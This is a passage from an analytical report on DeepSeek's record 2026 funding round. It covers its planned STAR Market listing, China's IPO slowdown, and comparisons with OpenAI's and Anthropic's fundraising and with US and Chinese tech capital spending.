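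The rules allow a broker to sponsor the listing of a company it partly owns, but the broker must review and disclose the conflict of interest. If disclosure is not enough, an unconnected broker has to join as lead sponsor. The investment bank CICC could not easily fill that role, since it also invested in DeepSeek.

The STAR Market requires sponsors to buy some of the shares they sell, so that a sponsor loses money if it sets the price too high. For the largest offerings, the sponsor must buy 2 percent of the shares, up to a limit of 1 billion yuan. CITIC's existing stake gives it the opposite incentive, because CITIC bought it before the IPO and gains from a higher price.

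The timing of CITIC's investment could be a bigger problem. Rules that the Securities Association of China issued in 2016 bar a broker's investment subsidiary from investing in a company once the broker has signed up to prepare the company's listing or has begun the work, whichever comes first. CITIC was doing due diligence by 9 September. The second round closed in October, and the registry recorded the subsidiary as a partner in November.

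CITIC may have committed the money before the due diligence began, though no report gives the date of its commitment. Alternatively, the regulator may not count early checks as work on the listing. If the timing did break the rule, DeepSeek could appoint another broker. 腾讯科技 reported that DeepSeek had been in contact with several.

### China's IPO slowdown

DeepSeek is preparing to list while Chinese regulators are limiting new share sales. On 3 November, the Financial Times reported, citing three people with knowledge of the discussions, that the CSRC had told investment banks to pause IPOs until markets recovered. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs, FT reports*, 2026).

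Some brokers had heard that IPOs would slow down or even stop, but bankers told the news agency Cailian Press that a tightening was more likely than a complete halt, according to 中金在线's *IPO要暂停了？* (2026). The reason was a fall in share prices. The CSI 300 index of large companies had lost 8.5 percent in October, its worst month in a decade, and the STAR Market's main index had fallen by almost 45 percent from its June high. New shares compete with existing ones for investors' money, so regulators restrict the supply when prices fall.

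| Measure | Figure for 2026 |
|---|---|
| IPOs completed by 25 November | 138, raising 229.4 billion yuan |
| Of these, on the STAR Market | 21, raising 106.9 billion yuan |
| Applications accepted, January to June | 242 |
| Applications accepted, July to October | 6 |
| Companies in the queue in early November | 396, seeking 428.2 billion yuan |
| Of these, for the STAR Market | 69 |
| Applications ended without a listing by late November | 83 |

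The totals for completed IPOs and ended applications come from 金融界's *A股IPO节奏或迎再平衡* (2026). 中金在线 gives the size of the queue, and Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half* (2026) compares the two halves of the year.

The fall in accepted applications exaggerates the slowdown. Audited accounts are normally valid for an application for six months, so many companies apply in late June, just before their year-end accounts expire. The exchanges accepted 198 applications that month, and a quiet summer and autumn would have followed in any case. December, when the mid-year accounts expire, will be a better test of the slowdown.

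Listing committees also kept approving nearly all the applications that reached them. Yicai Global counted 39 approvals out of 40 in the second half of the year, compared with 99 out of 103 in the first. But 43 applications, many from chip makers, had ended without a listing since July, compared with 32 in the first half.

### Special treatment for strategic companies

Before the market fell, the CSRC had been processing applications from strategic technology companies unusually fast. Caixin's *China’s Accelerated IPO Clearances Highlight Focus on Tech* (2026) reports that the robot maker Unitree received its registration 73 days after the exchange accepted its application. The previous STAR Market record was 88 days, set by the AI chip designer Moore Threads.

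The memory maker CXMT was the first company to use a "pre-review" procedure, in which the exchange privately examines a draft application. It listed on 27 July and raised more than 57.9 billion yuan, according to Deloitte China (2026). Selling additional shares brought the total to 66.6 billion yuan, or 62 percent of all the money raised on the STAR Market in 2026 up to late November.

DeepSeek would be a strong candidate for the same treatment. Wu Qing promised in June to support high-quality developers of large AI models, and the state already owns part of the company. On 27 November the regulator repeated that it would support good technology companies, but only while the market stayed stable. It also warned against "pseudo-technology" companies, but that description hardly fits DeepSeek.

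The size of the offering is the main reason to expect a delay. Selling 10 percent of DeepSeek at the second round's valuation would raise about 67 billion yuan, as much as CXMT raised. An industry insider told 腾讯科技 that the company could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing. At that value, selling 10 percent would raise 150 to 250 billion yuan, more than the whole STAR Market had raised in 2026. The insider gave no basis for the higher valuation, but even raising 67 billion yuan could pull money out of other technology shares.

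A senior banker told Cailian Press that large offerings might have to wait for a suitable moment. Caixin had linked the fast approvals to a market boom, which had ended by October. In early November, two strategic companies, xFusion and the memory maker YMTC, were still in the queue. YMTC wants to raise 33 billion yuan. xFusion had signed its tutoring agreement more than ten months earlier.

The slowdown is more likely to delay DeepSeek's share sale than its application. The company could complete its tutoring and the review while the market was weak, then sell shares at any time during the year for which the CSRC's approval is valid. If it applied between March and June 2027 and its review was as fast as Unitree's or Moore Threads', it could have approval between late May and late September. A six-month review, the upper end of the range that Yicai Global gives for CXMT and Unitree, would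 still allow trading to begin around the end of 2027. If the review took as long as xFusion's, DeepSeek would still be waiting at that point. YMTC's offering should give an early indication of whether the regulator is willing to let a very large technology company sell shares in a weak market.

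## The round compared with other AI funding and spending

DeepSeek's 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) is very probably the most that any Chinese AI company has raised at once. The sum is modest by American standards. Anthropic raised more than seven times as much from its stock market listing in November 2026, and in 2025 four American technology companies together spent that much on data centres and other long-lived assets about every two weeks.

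### Is it a Chinese record?

红星资本局 cited a market view that the round might be the largest single funding round in the history of Chinese AI, while China Daily wrote only that it would rank among China's largest fundraising rounds.

Within Chinese AI, the funding round closest in size is DeepSeek's own first round, which was about half as large. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, called that first round the biggest first-time raise by a Chinese start-up. Other Chinese model developers' rounds were far smaller.

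| Company | Fundraising | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | second round, 2026 | 15.8 |
| Ant Group | private round, 2018 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | first round, 2026 | 7.5 |
| Moonshot | private round, May 2026 | about 2 |
| StepFun | private round, January 2026 | about 0.7 |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong IPO, January 2026 | about 0.6 |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong IPO, January 2026 | about 0.6 |

DeepSeek's round is about eight times what Moonshot raised in May and more than 20 times what either Zhipu or MiniMax raised in its IPO. It would still be a record at 100 billion yuan, the lower end of the reported range, which is almost double the size of the first round.

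The claim is weaker for Chinese start-ups in general. Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, raised about $14 billion from private investors in 2018, roughly 90 billion yuan at the time. DeepSeek's round is a record in both currencies before adjusting for inflation. But American prices have risen by about 30 percent since 2018, so Ant's $14 billion would be worth some $18 billion today, more than DeepSeek raised. Chinese prices have risen by only around 10 percent, so DeepSeek's round remains slightly larger in yuan after inflation.

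These comparisons leave out companies that pay for AI from their profits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent do not need a record funding round to spend heavily on models and data centres.

### OpenAI's smaller round

While DeepSeek was doubling its round, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking in its own. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on six people familiar with the fundraising. By 24 October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion but was still seeking around $30 billion, according to *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (AiSeek, 2026).

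A week later, OpenAI cut its funding target to at most $20 billion. It had given investors until Friday 30 October to commit, and some reduced their allocations, HedgeCo.Net reported in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by then. The Financial Times still gave that figure on 1 December, when it reported that OpenAI had extended the commitment period and was struggling to raise the rest. OpenAI has also moved its IPO from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

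Investors objected to the price and to how fast OpenAI spends money. Faisal reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the last quarter, including share-based pay, compared with roughly $567 million at Anthropic. Kitson (2026) adds in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that some backers were annoyed that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. One adviser to wealthy clients said none of them was interested.

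OpenAI also lost some trust over its revenue figures. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September the company told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. That same month, Liang told DeepSeek's investors that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion and that higher prices had not driven customers away, according to China Daily, which cited The Information.

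OpenAI responded to the doubts by saying that its annualised revenue rose by more than 70 percent in the third quarter and that 1.2 billion people use its products every week, nearly 100 million of whom pay. It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027.

OpenAI is struggling only in relative terms. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and even the reduced price is about 45 percent higher per share than investors paid then. DeepSeek's share price rose by a similar 42 percent between its two rounds. The $11 billion that OpenAI had secured is about 70 percent of what DeepSeek raised in its second round.

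### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold a small part of these shares, so the company received $91.6 billion before fees. Some reports put the total at $81 billion because they leave out the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy.

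AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private placement at the same price. All seven supply chips or computing power to the AI industry. DeepSeek's shareholders also include such suppliers, but these seven invested about 1.6 times as much in Anthropic as all 31 partners of Hangzhou Chengyan and the state fund together invested in DeepSeek.

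| Fundraising in 2026 | Billion dollars | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | 122 | $852 billion |
| Anthropic, May | 65 | $965 billion |
| DeepSeek, second round | 15.8 | $91 billion |
| OpenAI, autumn (still open) | 11 of up to 20 | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic, IPO and private placement | 117.6 | $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's IPO was the largest in history, ahead of the roughly $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Demand was weaker than Anthropic's backers had hoped, since early expectations were for a $2 trillion valuation. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day and fell 8.5 percent on the second, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). That left them at about $89, still above the offer price.

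### Did investors prefer DeepSeek to American AI?

Money may appear to have shifted from American AI to DeepSeek in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's round shrank by a third while DeepSeek's doubled, and one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". Investors valued DeepSeek at about 91 times its annualised revenue, compared with roughly 25 times for OpenAI at its reduced valuation.

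Anthropic's IPO is the clearest evidence that investors had not turned away from American AI in general. It raised more than $100 billion a few weeks after DeepSeek's round closed. A shareholder in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from the IPO, which suggests that money was moving within the American industry.

The two rounds also drew on different investors. All the known partners in Hangzhou Chengyan are Chinese companies or funds that invest in China. They would find it difficult to buy shares in OpenAI, so probably few of them chose DeepSeek over an offer to invest in OpenAI. American rules have restricted American investment in Chinese developers of advanced AI since January 2025. OpenAI's expected backers are mostly American firms, along with SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi.

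DeepSeek also benefited from its timing. Its investors had been discussing a fixed price since August, and many had signed term sheets by 6 October. Share prices then fell in both countries. OpenAI's deadline came on a day when AI stocks dropped sharply, at the end of a week in which investors had questioned whether data centre spending would pay off. If DeepSeek had opened its round in late October, it might have had to accept a lower price too.

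The companies were also asking investors to finance different things. OpenAI's operating losses would add up to the size of DeepSeek's round in about three and a half months, although part of those losses is not cash. DeepSeek's losses are tiny by comparison, and its new money will mostly pay for expansion. The evidence supports only the conclusion that many investors found OpenAI too expensive at $1.25 trillion, not that they thought DeepSeek was a better investment.

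### Spending on data centres in both countries

Most of the money for AI comes from outside funding rounds. The largest technology companies pay for data centres, chips and networks mainly out of their profits and report the cost as capital expenditure. The table covers 2025, the last full calendar year. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure is the total from four quarterly reports. The yuan amounts are converted at the exchange rate of DeepSeek's second round.

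| Company | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | 132 |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | 118 |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | 91 |
| Meta | $72 billion | 72 |
| ByteDance | about 150 billion yuan | 22 |
| Alibaba (year to September) | about 120 billion yuan | 18 |
| Tencent | about 79 billion yuan | 12 |

ByteDance is not listed and does not publish this figure, so the table uses a Financial Times report from December 2025. The other figures come from the companies' own results, and the companies define them slightly differently. Microsoft and Meta, for example, count some leased equipment.

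The four American companies spent about $413 billion, or $1.13 billion a day. DeepSeek's $15.8 billion equals 14 days of that spending. The companies planned to spend much more in 2026. When they published their 2025 results, Amazon forecast about $200 billion, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. At the middle of those ranges, these three alone would spend $15.8 billion in under 12 days. However, HedgeCo.Net reported that by late October several large technology companies were reporting or forecasting less capital expenditure than analysts had expected.

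The round is large by Chinese standards. The three Chinese companies together spent about 349 billion yuan, so DeepSeek's 105.5 billion equals 110 days of their combined spending. It is a third more than Tencent's capital expenditure for the year. DeepSeek, which had revenue of about $7 million in 2025, can now spend on the scale of one of China's biggest internet groups, at least for a year.

### Why "14 days" is misleading

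The main problem with the 14-day figure is that it compares a one-time sum with annual spending, which makes DeepSeek look better funded relative to the American companies than it is. Amazon and the others can spend similar sums again next year if their profits hold up, whereas DeepSeek would have to find new investors, borrow or earn the money. If it spread the second round over three years, it would have about $5.3 billion a year, less than five days of the American companies' 2025 spending.

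In another respect, the comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, because the American companies are building for more than one AI laboratory. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to thousands of customers, and their data centres also run websites, company databases, search and video. Amazon's total even includes warehouses. Part of the spending does benefit DeepSeek's direct competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from these companies, but none of the four reports how large that part is.

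Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic avoids both problems. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in its two rounds of 2026, including Liang's own money. OpenAI has raised $133 billion since March, nearly six times as much, and Anthropic has raised $183 billion since May, nearly eight times as much. These gaps are much smaller than the one between DeepSeek and the four big spenders.

Engineers, construction and electricity usually cost less in China than in the United States, so DeepSeek's money goes further on projects like the planned Ulanqab data centre. It goes less far on chips, the largest cost, because DeepSeek can't legally buy the best ones. Converting yuan into dollars at the market rate therefore probably doesn't understate DeepSeek's purchasing power by much, and may overstate it.

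DeepSeek's models have also needed less computing than comparable American ones. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million processor-hours to train, according to its technical report. Meta reported 30.8 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months earlier. Both companies used Nvidia chips of the same generation, and V3 matched or beat the Meta model on many tests. Anyone who judged DeepSeek only by its spending or chips in 2024 would therefore have badly underestimated it. But Llama used an unusually large amount of computing for its abilities, and neither figure includes the experiments before the final training run.

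### Whether the gap matters

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that money and chips decide the outcome. He accepted that DeepSeek had made real improvements in efficiency, but said that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year for everyone, and that V3 was roughly in line with that trend. He also argued that companies spend the savings on training better models, because more capable models are worth so much more. A laboratory with ten times the computing power should therefore stay ahead of an equally efficient one. Amodei expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

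Amodei has an interest in this argument, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was defending export controls that hold back Chinese rivals. His reasoning also depends on American laboratories being about as efficient as DeepSeek. This is a fair assumption over a year or two, because DeepSeek publishes its methods along with its models, so the laboratories can copy much of what it does.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the AI company 01.AI, made the opposite case. In March 2025 he told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind in everything, but was now perhaps three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in certain areas. He said the American chip restrictions caused difficulties in the short term but also forced Chinese companies to find better algorithms. Liang had made a similar argument in a 2024 interview, saying that secrecy gives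 a company only a short-lived advantage in a disruptive technology.

On this view, a follower can do well without matching the leader's budget. The leader pays for the failed experiments, and the follower learns which approach works. If the follower offers a nearly equal model at a small fraction of the price, many customers will take it. DeepSeek's revenue is some evidence for this, since it grew to an annualised $1 billion while the company's models trailed the best American ones. Lee had an interest too, because 01.AI had started to build its business products on DeepSeek's models.

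Dina goes further and claims that American pressure helped DeepSeek by pushing it to raise more money than ever before. This is not convincing. Liang reportedly decided to raise money because of Anthropic's Mythos, a better model from a richer competitor, which supports Amodei's view of what matters.

Lee's argument is strongest for everyday uses, such as customer service or routine programming, where a model that is a few months old can be good enough. It is much weaker for the most advanced models, which Liang wants to build. His own decisions are the best evidence for this. Although DeepSeek was better than almost anyone at doing without money, its founder gave up a policy of refusing outside investors, sold about a quarter of the company's enlarged share capital within half a year and planned a gigawatt of computing.

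However, more money would close only part of the gap with the American companies. In the same 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. Money has since become a problem too, but the ban remains. If Chinese factories can't make enough good processors, a third round of the same size would mostly raise the price that DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors pay for them.
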